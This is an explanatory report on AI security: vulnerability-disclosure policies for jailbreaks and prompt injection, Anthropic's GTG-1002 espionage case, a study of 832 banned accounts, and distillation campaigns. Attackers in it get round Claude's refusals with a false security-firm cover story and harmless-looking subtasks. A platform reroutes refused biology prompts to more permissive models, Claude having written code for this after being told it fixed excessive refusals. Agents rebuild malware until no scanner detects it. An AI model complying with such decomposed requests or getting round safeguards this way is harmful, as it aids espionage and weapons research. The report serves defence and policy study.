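Google, like OpenAI, refuses to pay security bounties for jailbreaks. According to its policy, as quoted in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", and preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The first reason makes sense if the aim is to protect users from one another, as it usually is in computer security. It makes much less sense for misuse, where the victim may never have used the product. For example, a person who obtains instructions for a weapon affects only their own session until they use the weapon.

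Google handles these reports through a separate channel for abuse risks, which it says often come with a product's ordinary features. It sorts prompt-based attacks into four categories, accepts three in its main AI bounty, and sends the fourth, content violations, elsewhere. Theft of a model's design or internal values is in scope because it threatens Google's intellectual property.

Anthropic's policy invites reports on any safety concern about Claude. The company has paid for universal jailbreaks, as in its 2025 classifier challenge. The reporting programme it set up after the Fable 5 suspension accepts cyber jailbreaks but doesn't pay for them. Anthropic therefore seems more willing than Google to treat a jailbreak as a finding in its own right, at least when the jailbreak could contribute to severe harm. A researcher with a less serious jailbreak can report it to either company but is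 unlikely to be paid much.

### Most vendors have less to offer

These three companies are unusual in having detailed rules. Piao and colleagues looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell products with substantial AI in them, using lists from the market research firm Gartner. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw, 40% ran a bounty, and the rest accepted reports without paying or gave little more than a contact address.

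Only 48 of the companies (18%) mentioned AI-specific problems in their policies. Fewer would welcome a report, because some mention a problem only to exclude it. In the earliest example, from 2018, Tripadvisor added a line to its policy excluding its AI product.

| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying or extracting a model | 9 | 1 |
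| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, but it is fairly clear that companies accept a flaw more readily if it resembles a conventional security problem or threatens their own property than if the problem is what the model writes. Their reasons for excluding flaws included a lack of measurable security impact, expected model behaviour and results that researchers couldn't reproduce.

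These are sensible reasons for a security team to turn down a report, but together they exclude much of what goes wrong. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving 47 of the companies and found that most of the incidents concerned harmful content, while the policies focused on technical flaws. As a result, a company with an excellent bounty programme can still hear little about the problems its users are most likely to meet.

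The study measured written rules, so it can't show how helpful companies are in practice or how long they take to reply to reports. Its data end in August 2025, before OpenAI opened its safety programme.

### One report to several developers

Aim waited to publish until Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak, and hoped that other companies with similar weaknesses would then "wake up". Those companies had no public warning about EchoLeak until June. Coordinated disclosure protects customers of the company that receives the report, but it can leave customers of other vulnerable companies exposed for longer.

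Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, propose a shared reporting system to deal with this. They examined 12 existing ways to report AI flaws or incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers didn't know where to report a flaw. The reporting forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and often didn't ask for details that a developer needs, such as whether someone found the flaw in the Claude app or in another company's product built on Claude. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same attack might work on the competitors' systems.

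People reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI first answer whether it has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine which further questions appear. They have to fill in only six fields but can fill in up to 30. The system then produces a standard, machine-readable report, and the reporter chooses which developers, security agencies and incident databases receive it. Reporters can also download the report and send it themselves. FLARE-AI does not store a copy by default.

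This would solve a problem for someone with a jailbreak that works on several models. It would have been less straightforward for EchoLeak, because telling ten companies about an unrepaired flaw lets each check its own product, but any of them could leak the details. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might target a system that gathers such information, and that small developers may struggle to connect to it. Letting the reporter choose each recipient helps, although the reporter may not know which companies can keep a secret.

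The evidence for FLARE-AI is still mostly about its design. Security researchers tried early versions of the form with flaws they had already found, and their comments led to changes. Nobody has yet shown that it increases the number of useful reports or speeds up repairs. A shared form also can't make developers accept problems that their own rules exclude. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all contributed advice, which makes them more likely to read the reports but doesn't oblige them to act.

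### Secrecy and legal risk

A working biological jailbreak prompt and the model's answers could both help someone cause harm, which is a good argument for keeping them secret. But OpenAI's agreement also covers information to which this argument doesn't apply. The company could publish how many people took part, how long they spent and how many succeeded, none of which would help an attacker. Anthropic published figures of this kind, including the number of winners, after its 2025 classifier challenge.

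A non-disclosure agreement also reduces a researcher's leverage over a developer. Under coordinated disclosure, the developer has a reason to finish the repair because the researcher can publish, as Aim could throughout the five months. A researcher who has signed away the right to publish has to trust the developer to act, and may be unable to warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

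Researchers who test a product without an invitation also face a legal risk, because trying to break a safeguard may violate a company's terms of use or, in some cases, the law. A safe harbour is a promise to protect researchers who act in good faith and follow stated rules, usually by not taking legal action against them. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, but in only 18% of the others. Counting companies with no policy, roughly one company in five offered a safe harbour.

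Even a generous promise not to sue researchers binds only the company that makes it, but testing an agent may also involve other companies' websites and services. OpenAI tells researchers who test its agents' connections to outside tools to comply with the tool providers' terms. A promise not to sue also may not prevent an account ban. An independent researcher who behaved like the red-teamers whom OpenAI banned in its enforcement test of ChatGPT agent could lose access during an investigation. A safe harbour should therefore also cover account enforcement, perhaps by letting researchers register before they begin.

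No company can exempt researchers from criminal law. If a researcher finds that an image model produces child sexual abuse material, keeping or submitting the evidence may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that only one of the 12 systems they surveyed gave guidance on this. FLARE-AI directs people who report such material to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the material. Longpre and colleagues still regard legal protection for good-faith researchers as essential, because a better reporting form doesn't settle whether they are liable.

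### Rewards for the wrong people

Companies have reasons to be careful about whom they protect and pay. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker whom the company suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money to keep it private. The attacker claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. The payments came through HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies. This is the attacker's own account and may be a boast.

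If this is true, the companies paid for real reports from a person who was stealing from them at the same time. A safe harbour wouldn't have to protect him, since extortion is plainly outside any good-faith rule, but a company can exclude him only if it connects the reporter with the intruder. The attacker also appeared to collect other people's bug reports to plan attacks on particular targets, which makes the worry about gathering reports in one place more concrete.

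Worthless reports are a much more common nuisance. According to Clubic, curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of unreliable submissions, many of them written with AI. OpenAI's bonus for high-quality reports may discourage such submissions because it rewards researchers who provide a reliable demonstration of the flaw, though the company doesn't present the bonus as a response to the problem.

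Checking reporters' identities would make it harder for criminals to collect rewards. It would also deter some honest people, such as an employee who finds a flaw in a partner's product or a researcher who fears a lawsuit. Only three of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed accept anonymous reports, and of those three, only Anthropic's belongs to an AI developer. One compromise would be to accept reports from anyone but require identification before paying, so that an anonymous researcher could still get a dangerous flaw fixed.

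## Investigating hackers who use AI: the GTG-1002 campaign and 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's threat intelligence team has investigated many abusers, including the extortionist who claimed to have collected bounties from his own victims. The team's best-known case is an espionage campaign from September 2025, which Anthropic disclosed that November. Anthropic labelled the group behind the campaign GTG-1002 and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state had sponsored the group.

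### From an alert to a ten-day investigation

Anthropic runs several automated systems to detect suspicious activity, including classifiers and YARA rules, which search for known patterns in text or code. In mid-September, one of these systems raised an alert and investigators began work at once. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified under oath to Congress in December that the company had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. His testimony is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

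Over the next ten days, the investigators banned accounts as they found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. They used Claude to go through the enormous amount of data. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers had targeted about 30 organisations but got into only a handful. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

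Anthropic also found signs that GTG-1002 had given other teams its access to some victims' networks. Banning a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside a company's network, so the warnings to victims probably mattered at least as much as the bans. Anthropic says it notified organisations "as appropriate", so it's unclear whether it notified all 30.

### How much of the work Claude did

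The attackers had built a program that controlled many copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A person entered a target, and the program divided the operation into small tasks. Claude used ordinary open-source security tools to look for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. A person had to approve each break-in, the use of stolen passwords on further systems and the final theft of data. Anthropic estimates that each target required perhaps four to six such decisions, and that AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

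Two examples in the full report suggest that people spent even less time than this once an attack was running. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, with five to twenty minutes of review. If the shortest reviews followed the shortest runs and the longest reviews followed the longest runs, people contributed roughly 3 to 5% of the hours.

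These estimates leave out the preparation. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads the investigators, said that building the framework was the hardest part and took a lot of human work. He thought the operation would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. The attackers could reuse the framework, so the human work per target would fall as they added targets.

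The attackers also had to check Claude's results, because it claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but better models are likely to reduce it.

### Why the model did not refuse

Claude's refusal training does work against a plain request. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025) describes asking Claude Code for a hacking program and being bluntly refused. GTG-1002's operators avoided this by posing as employees of a legitimate security firm testing its clients' defences, and by using a framework that gave each copy of Claude a task that looked reasonable by itself. They also spread the tasks over many accounts and hid where their traffic came from.

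In an experiment, Brown and colleagues had measured the effect of dividing up harmful questions, and a well-funded group did something similar in these real attacks. Better refusal training might have made the model less likely to accept the cover story. It would have helped much less with the individual tasks, because honest security testers ask for the same scans and code every day.

At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that a request to find one's own vulnerabilities should raise an instant flag, but most defensive security work involves such requests. Refusing them would make Claude nearly useless to defenders, and sending them to human reviewers would leave the reviewers searching for a few real attacks among many ordinary jobs. Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually exposed GTG-1002. At its peak the group made thousands of requests, often several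 per second, and a system that follows activity over time can recognise this pattern even if each request looks harmless.

Without that monitoring and the people behind it, Anthropic would have had no reason to ban the accounts or warn the victims. Afterwards, it improved its cyber classifiers and began work on systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier and on ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts. Anthropic doesn't describe testing the improved classifiers on the campaign, so it is hard to know whether they would have caught GTG-1002 in two days instead of two weeks.

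### What outsiders could check

Many security professionals were unimpressed by the report. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as an attacker's internet addresses) that let others search for the same attacker. Murray pointed out that organisations therefore had no way to tell whether they had also been victims.

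Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Graham said the recipients included other leading AI developers. This answers the worry that Anthropic had kept the evidence to itself, and the recipients were well placed to look for the group elsewhere. But private sharing doesn't help a chemical manufacturer with no such agreement, unless Anthropic knew the company was a target.

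Jen Easterly, a former director of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but asked which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools. Her question matters because the attackers mostly used standard tools. Anthropic's case rests on how the attackers combined these tools and how little they had to supervise them, but the prompts and logs that would show this are not public.

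In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubts that attackers can get models to do things nobody else can, and asks why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time. He seems to misread the 80 to 90% figure, which is the share of the work that AI did. Anthropic hasn't said how often Claude refused or failed. Most of the break-ins didn't succeed, so Claude could have been fairly unreliable.

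Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that use fear to get rules that favour them. Anthropic does have interests here, since Graham argued in the same testimony for keeping advanced chips from China, which would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. His account of the attack may still be true, but that is a good reason to want independent confirmation.

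The attribution to China is difficult to check for the same reason. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese groups, and targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security. He also noted that the operators worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared inactive on a Chinese holiday. Working hours are easy to imitate, so the infrastructure is probably better evidence, but outsiders can't examine it. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state group would choose a closely watched American model over a private one, and suspected that the attackers wanted to be noticed.

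Relying on one company's account also makes errors hard to catch. Anthropic first said that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* still gave the original rate more than a month later. CyberScoop's article opened by saying that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had said that about 30 were targeted.

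Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, nevertheless gives a good reason to value such reports. He says the early stages of the attack took place partly in Anthropic's systems, where the targets' security teams couldn't see them. He overstates this a little, because scanning a company's network can leave traces there, but the planning and the writing of attack code left evidence that only Anthropic had.

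### Scoring 832 banned accounts

A single campaign can't show what most attackers do with AI. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues published a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The team chose these from a larger set of banned accounts because they had enough detail to compare with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques.

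For each account, the team summarized what the user had done and matched those actions to entries in the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, from the first look at a target to the final damage. The most common use of Claude was preparing for an attack. More than two thirds of the accounts used it to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others inside a victim's network.

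The team also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. A traditional formula for the risk of an attack multiplies its parts:

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

When a risk score multiplies its parts, a zero in any part makes the risk zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attacker with no way in does no damage. Anthropic's score instead adds three parts: the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact.

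Guru and colleagues explain the choice with two cases. In the first, an inexperienced user who is experimenting gets Claude to produce an exploit that can spread by itself. Because the user has no harmful intent, multiplication would give a score of zero, even though Anthropic would badly want to know about the exploit. In the second, a user with obvious criminal intent has working malware but no known victim. Multiplication would again give zero, even though stopping the user at this point could do the most good.

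Suppose, for example, that the three parts of the first case score 0, 0.9 and 0.6 out of 1. Their product is 0, but their average is 0.5, high enough to get an investigator's attention. Unlike the product, the average doesn't measure how likely an attack is to succeed. It can help staff decide whom to investigate first, but it would be a poor basis for an automatic ban, since the curious beginner might score as high as a criminal.

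### What predicted a high score

Neither an attacker's technical skill nor the number of different techniques they used was a good predictor of the risk score, though investigators often judge attackers by one or the other.

| Characteristic | Relation to the risk score |
|---|---|
| Technical skill | Weak correlation, *r* = 0.28 |
| Number of techniques | Weak correlation, *r* = 0.27 |
| Chat, programming tool or direct connection for software | No statistically clear difference |
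| Lateral movement | Average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts |

A correlation of 0.28 means differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in the score (0.28² ≈ 0.08). Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score before calculating this correlation, because otherwise they would partly have been comparing skill with itself.

They don't describe a similar correction for lateral movement. Using Claude inside a victim's network tends to raise the scores for impact and for the model's contribution almost by definition, so part of the ten-point difference may come from how the score works. The finding is still useful for deciding which activity to look for, but it is weaker evidence that these 54 users went on to do more damage than the others.

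GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, more than the median account's 16 but fewer than several low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues think it differed from those accounts because its framework let Claude carry out one stage after another with little supervision. The ATT&CK catalogue had no entry for this, and Anthropic is discussing possible additions with MITRE, which maintains the catalogue.

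Anthropic has used the study to change several safeguards. It updated its classifiers to look for the techniques associated with high scores, and extended its probes of the model's internal calculations. It is also developing ways to recognise AI agents that carry out many stages of an attack by themselves. On its most capable models, Anthropic now blocks clearly prohibited requests, such as ransomware development, as they arrive. Riskier dual-use work goes through its verification programme for defenders.

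These changes follow sensibly from the findings, but Anthropic hasn't published a retest. It could run the new classifiers on the old records and report how much earlier they would have flagged the 832 accounts and how many honest security professionals they would also have flagged.

### Did attackers become more dangerous?

The share of accounts in the study with medium or higher risk rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the next six. Guru and colleagues see this increase as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

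It is possible to work out how large that contribution would have to be. In the first half there were about 0.50 riskier accounts for each low-risk one (33.5 ÷ 66.5), and in the second there were about 1.28 (56.1 ÷ 43.9). If the real mix of users had stayed the same, riskier users would have had to become about two and a half times as likely to enter the study, relative to low-risk users:

1.28 ÷ 0.50 ≈ 2.5.

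That change is large but plausible. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 almost exactly halfway through the study and then improved its detection of that kind of attack. The choice of accounts could also have affected the result, because an agent that works inside a victim's network for hours leaves a much more detailed record than someone who asks for one malicious script. As Anthropic saw more agent activity, more of the riskier accounts would have had enough detail to qualify.

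Some other evidence does suggest a real change. In the second half, the team saw Claude used less for phishing and developing tools, and more for tasks that usually mean the attacker is already inside a network, such as looking for user accounts. Better detection could also explain some of this. Both probably contributed, but the published figures don't show how much each did.

Another weakness of the score is that Anthropic chose the accounts, wrote the summaries and designed the scale. Nobody outside the company appears to have scored a sample of the same accounts to see whether the results would be similar. Verizon used part of the analysis in its annual data breach report, but that isn't an independent check of the scores.

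Even the number of attackers is uncertain. The study treats each account as one "actor", but GTG-1002 ran many accounts at once. Conversely, Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes an account that a reseller shared among more than a dozen unrelated customers. It also describes a hacktivist who worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let software use Claude at a customer's expense. To Anthropic, this abuse would at first have appeared to come from the keys' owners.

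### GTG-20006 and malware that rebuilds itself

The September report covers cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Anthropic, many kinds of attackers, from state services to individuals, now work the way GTG-1002 did. In one group that targeted about fifty organisations, two operators were undergraduates at a Chinese university. This fits the earlier finding that skill is a poor guide to risk. However, Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, so the cases can't show how common such groups are.

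The most important case for defenders is probably GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, including government ministries, embassies and defence companies, and was particularly interested in Ukraine and military drones. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

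GTG-20006 used AI at every stage, but how it maintained its malware was especially troubling. AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malicious programs. If a product detected one, the agents kept altering and rebuilding the program until no product did. People stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions that controlled the process.

Security companies normally hinder attackers by publishing indicators, the characteristics of a malicious program, which forces the attackers to write a new one. This hinders an attacker much less if they can write new programs automatically, so the indicators that critics wanted from Anthropic in 2025 may go out of date faster than indicators used to. They can still help an organisation find out whether it has already been a victim, and Anthropic included indicators for several groups in the September report.

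Refusal training could have stopped some of this work, since rebuilding malware to avoid detection is hard to mistake for legitimate work once its purpose is clear. Anthropic doesn't explain in detail how the group got Claude to comply. It banned GTG-1002 relatively quickly but gives no comparable timetable for GTG-20006, so readers can't tell whether detection had improved.

This case has somewhat better outside support than GTG-1002. In July 2026, Microsoft's threat intelligence team published a report on one of the group's methods, redirecting guests on hotel Wi-Fi networks to malicious software. Microsoft's evidence supports the claim that those attacks happened, but that doesn't mean Microsoft could confirm what Claude contributed to them.

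Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards than the older models these attackers used. The safeguards may be part of the reason, but the evidence is weak because Fable 5 was available for only about two months of the period and Mythos was available only to selected organisations.

### Biology research through hidden accounts

The September report also includes five biology cases. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence that its platform might be misused to develop biological weapons. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. It withholds their names, institutions and countries.

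In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for Claude's help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, spread more easily and evade the immune system better. Such work could lead to a vaccine or make the virus more dangerous. Although the classifier had blocked every related exchange, Anthropic investigated, partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute.

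The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. It hid its users' locations and used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that hid the traffic, and told the affected AI developers and government authorities, but the operator was back within days.

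After the platform returned, its developer improved the way it got around refusals and wrote a test that failed if a forbidden biology prompt reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code for this rerouting, because the developer described the job as a fix for excessive refusals. Refusal training and classifiers kept Claude from answering the questions, but the scientists could still get answers from other models.

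In the second case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan and analyse work on how a dangerous bird flu virus adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this subject, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these models provided mostly clerical help. The classifiers therefore reduced the quality of the help without ending it, which is a benefit as long as the weakest available model stays weak.

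In the third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus. The classifiers allowed this because the research was explicitly about weakening a virus. Anthropic points out that knowing which genes help a virus evade the immune system would be equally useful for preserving or strengthening that ability. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins. In one of them, the user asked Claude to keep progress reports vague about the substances.

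The military institute, the disguised location and the request for vagueness made the research more worrying, but an honest vaccine researcher could have asked many of the same scientific questions. Anthropic's investigators had to judge the researchers' intent, and they could have been wrong about some of them.

Anthropic now restricts a wide range of dual-use biology on its recent models, most strictly on Fable 5. It says this is because tests can no longer rule out that these models would help with dangerous research, and that it has also used the findings from the five cases in its safeguards. The restrictions will affect many more honest biologists than dangerous ones. Anthropic doesn't say how many legitimate requests they block, so it is hard to judge whether they are set at the right level.

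### How much abuse goes unseen

The biology platform automated the use of several AI models alongside ordinary tools, a practice OpenAI had noted in its February 2026 threat report. Any one company's report may therefore understate an operation.

Royal Hansen, a Google vice president for security, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that state-backed attackers had until recently used AI mostly for research, troubleshooting and writing. Google had since found malicious programs that call on a language model while they run, for instance to write new code or disguise themselves. Hansen described this as an early development. Malware found in a real attack can reveal the use of any company's model, so it can fill some of the gaps in a developer's account records, but it would miss an attacker who used AI only to plan.

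The 832 accounts don't show the total amount of abuse. They are a selection from those that Anthropic detected, and the number it didn't detect could be small or very large. The number of bans could rise because of more abuse, better detection or both, and it could fall because abusers gave up or learned to hide.

Companies could make a rough estimate with a method that biologists use to count animals, if they had two separate ways of finding abusers. Suppose that a developer's automated systems find 400 abusive accounts, that tips from other organisations lead to 100, and that 50 accounts are on both lists. The automated systems caught half of the accounts that the tips revealed, so they may be catching about half of all abusive accounts. The estimated total would be

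400 × 100 ÷ 50 = 800,

of which the two lists together contain 450. The other 350 would be unseen.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an account more likely to be on the other. In practice, careless abusers are easier to find in both ways and careful ones may escape both, so the true total would probably be higher than the estimate. Guru and colleagues say that automated safeguards and human investigations both contributed to their 832 accounts, but they don't say how many came from each or how many came from both. An attacker who runs an open model on a private computer would not be on any developer's list.

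## Copying a model through fraudulent accounts: the distillation cases of 2026

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Outsiders can send a guarded model a great many questions, save the answers and train a weaker model to produce similar ones, which copies much of what the stronger model can do without breaking into any systems. Nearly all the questions can be harmless, such as requests to repair a program or analyse sales figures, so training the stronger model to refuse harmful requests does little to prevent the copying.

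Distillation is also a common and legitimate technique. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University, explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones. The companies object when somebody distils their models into a competing one, which their terms forbid, and especially when that person uses false identities to do it.

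### From 16 million exchanges to 151 million

Anthropic made its first detailed accusations in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

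The threat report of September 2026, which also covers the hacking and biology cases, accuses seven Chinese companies. Anthropic links operators affiliated with Alibaba to over 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The operators mainly wanted Claude's reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. Another model can learn from these traces how to reach the answer. Anthropic says Alibaba used them to train several versions of its Qwen models.

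In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic had given a much lower figure for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. If both counts are complete, at least 122 million exchanges came in the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day before. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. Traffic may have surged, or Anthropic may have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after it wrote the letter.

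Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, passed Claude's answers off as their own and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One of its users, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted data from hundreds of surveillance cameras to find out whether one person was behaving abnormally. A request to DeepSeek exposed working credentials for a Russian government database.

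### Why a limit on each account is not enough

A simple defence would be to limit how many requests an account can make in a day. On Alibaba's busiest day, the average account made

3,000,000 ÷ 3,500 ≈ 860 exchanges.

A rate of 860 requests a day is about one every 100 seconds, day and night. No person could type requests at that rate around the clock, but a programming agent sends one at every step of a task, so an honest developer running several agents could easily exceed 860 a day. The other campaigns were even less conspicuous.

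| Company accused | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | one day | about 860 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai), one campaign | 770,609 | 273 | ten days | about 280 |
| Alibaba, June count | 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 days | about 26 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | ten days | about 6 |

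Except for the first row, these averages assume that every account lasted the whole period. Anthropic was banning accounts during some of these campaigns, so the active accounts probably sent more requests per day than the averages show. But an account that sends six requests a day, or even sixty, looks like an ordinary customer's.

A copier can also get around a stricter limit by opening more accounts. With a limit of 150 requests per account per day, the busiest day's traffic would need 20,000 accounts, and Anthropic had already found one network that ran more than 20,000 at once. The limit would raise the copier's costs somewhat and annoy many programmers. A developer therefore has to work out which accounts belong together and then measure their combined activity.

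### Linking the accounts

Anthropic first looks for irregular accounts, such as those that use a disposable email address and a virtual payment card, or that connect through a household internet address that hides the user's real location. Many honest people do one of these things, so investigators then look for traits that several accounts share. The accounts in DeepSeek's campaign used the same payment methods and sent requests in identical patterns at coordinated times.

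Investigators then examine the prompts. In Anthropic's example, a prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights with complete reasoning. One such prompt is not suspicious on its own, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, suggest that somebody is collecting training data. Finally, investigators try to identify the organisation. Details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its published product plans.

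Several pieces of evidence have to support the same conclusion, because honest businesses can produce many of the same signs. Colleagues may share a payment card and a network, and an application built on Claude may send almost the same instructions for each of its customers.

Copiers also pay resellers to help them hide. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes resellers known as transfer stations, which sell people access to American models in countries where the developers don't offer it. They conceal who the customer is and where the request came from, and they mix the copier's traffic with ordinary questions about coding or translation. They can't conceal the prompt, because the model has to process it. But if the request goes through a cloud company, the model's developer may never see the prompt. Amazon, for example, promises not to share its cloud customers' inputs with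 the companies whose models it hosts.

Relayed conversations are even harder to recognise by their prompts, because real customers' questions vary as much as anyone else's. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another of the seven companies, got some of its material by buying saved conversations from data vendors, which doesn't require an account.

### Bans, identity checks and altered answers

Bans alone achieved little against Alibaba. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved to a second pool. CNAS found that one large reseller lists a "ban cost" among its normal expenses. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a network so it can act against all of the network's accounts together, although some copying presumably continues while it investigates.

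Identity checks should be harder for fraudulent operators to get around than bans, because a convincing false identity costs more than a new email address. Anthropic can require a check when an account seems to be reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country, and it bans users who fail. Checks work less well against stolen API keys, because the account belongs to a real customer who would pass.

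A developer can also make its model's answers less useful for training other models. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full trace, and Fable 5.1 restricts a common way of extracting it. Training a model to refuse does help here, because a request for the hidden trace is one of the few distillation requests that the model can recognise as improper. In one campaign, an unnamed company red teamed Claude for its own benefit, trying more than 12,000 ways to extract its reasoning. Most failed, but the company needed only a few to work, and it used those in a larger campaign.

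Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, which Google says it recognised as it happened. The report also mentions defences that can make a copied model perform worse. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA advised developers to subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers, without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that any ordinary customer wrongly suspected would receive worse answers with no way to know.

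That objection seems serious, because a customer who gets a quietly damaged answer may put it into a product or a medical paper, whereas a banned customer can at least appeal. Showing every user only a summary of the model's reasoning avoids the problem, since the developer doesn't have to guess who is copying the model, but it means honest users can't check the full reasoning.

The best sign that any of these protections works is Anthropic's account of Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up because the model's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

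### Sharing signals between competitors

Because each developer has only part of the evidence, Anthropic gives technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It says partners who saw the same activity helped it attribute some of the February campaigns. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since agreed to share information about such campaigns.

Toner says company lawyers recommend limiting this exchange because cooperation between competitors can lead to antitrust claims. CNAS adds that the Stored Communications Act, an American privacy law, restricts what providers may disclose about customers, and that nobody has settled how its exceptions apply here. Both want the government to issue guidance.

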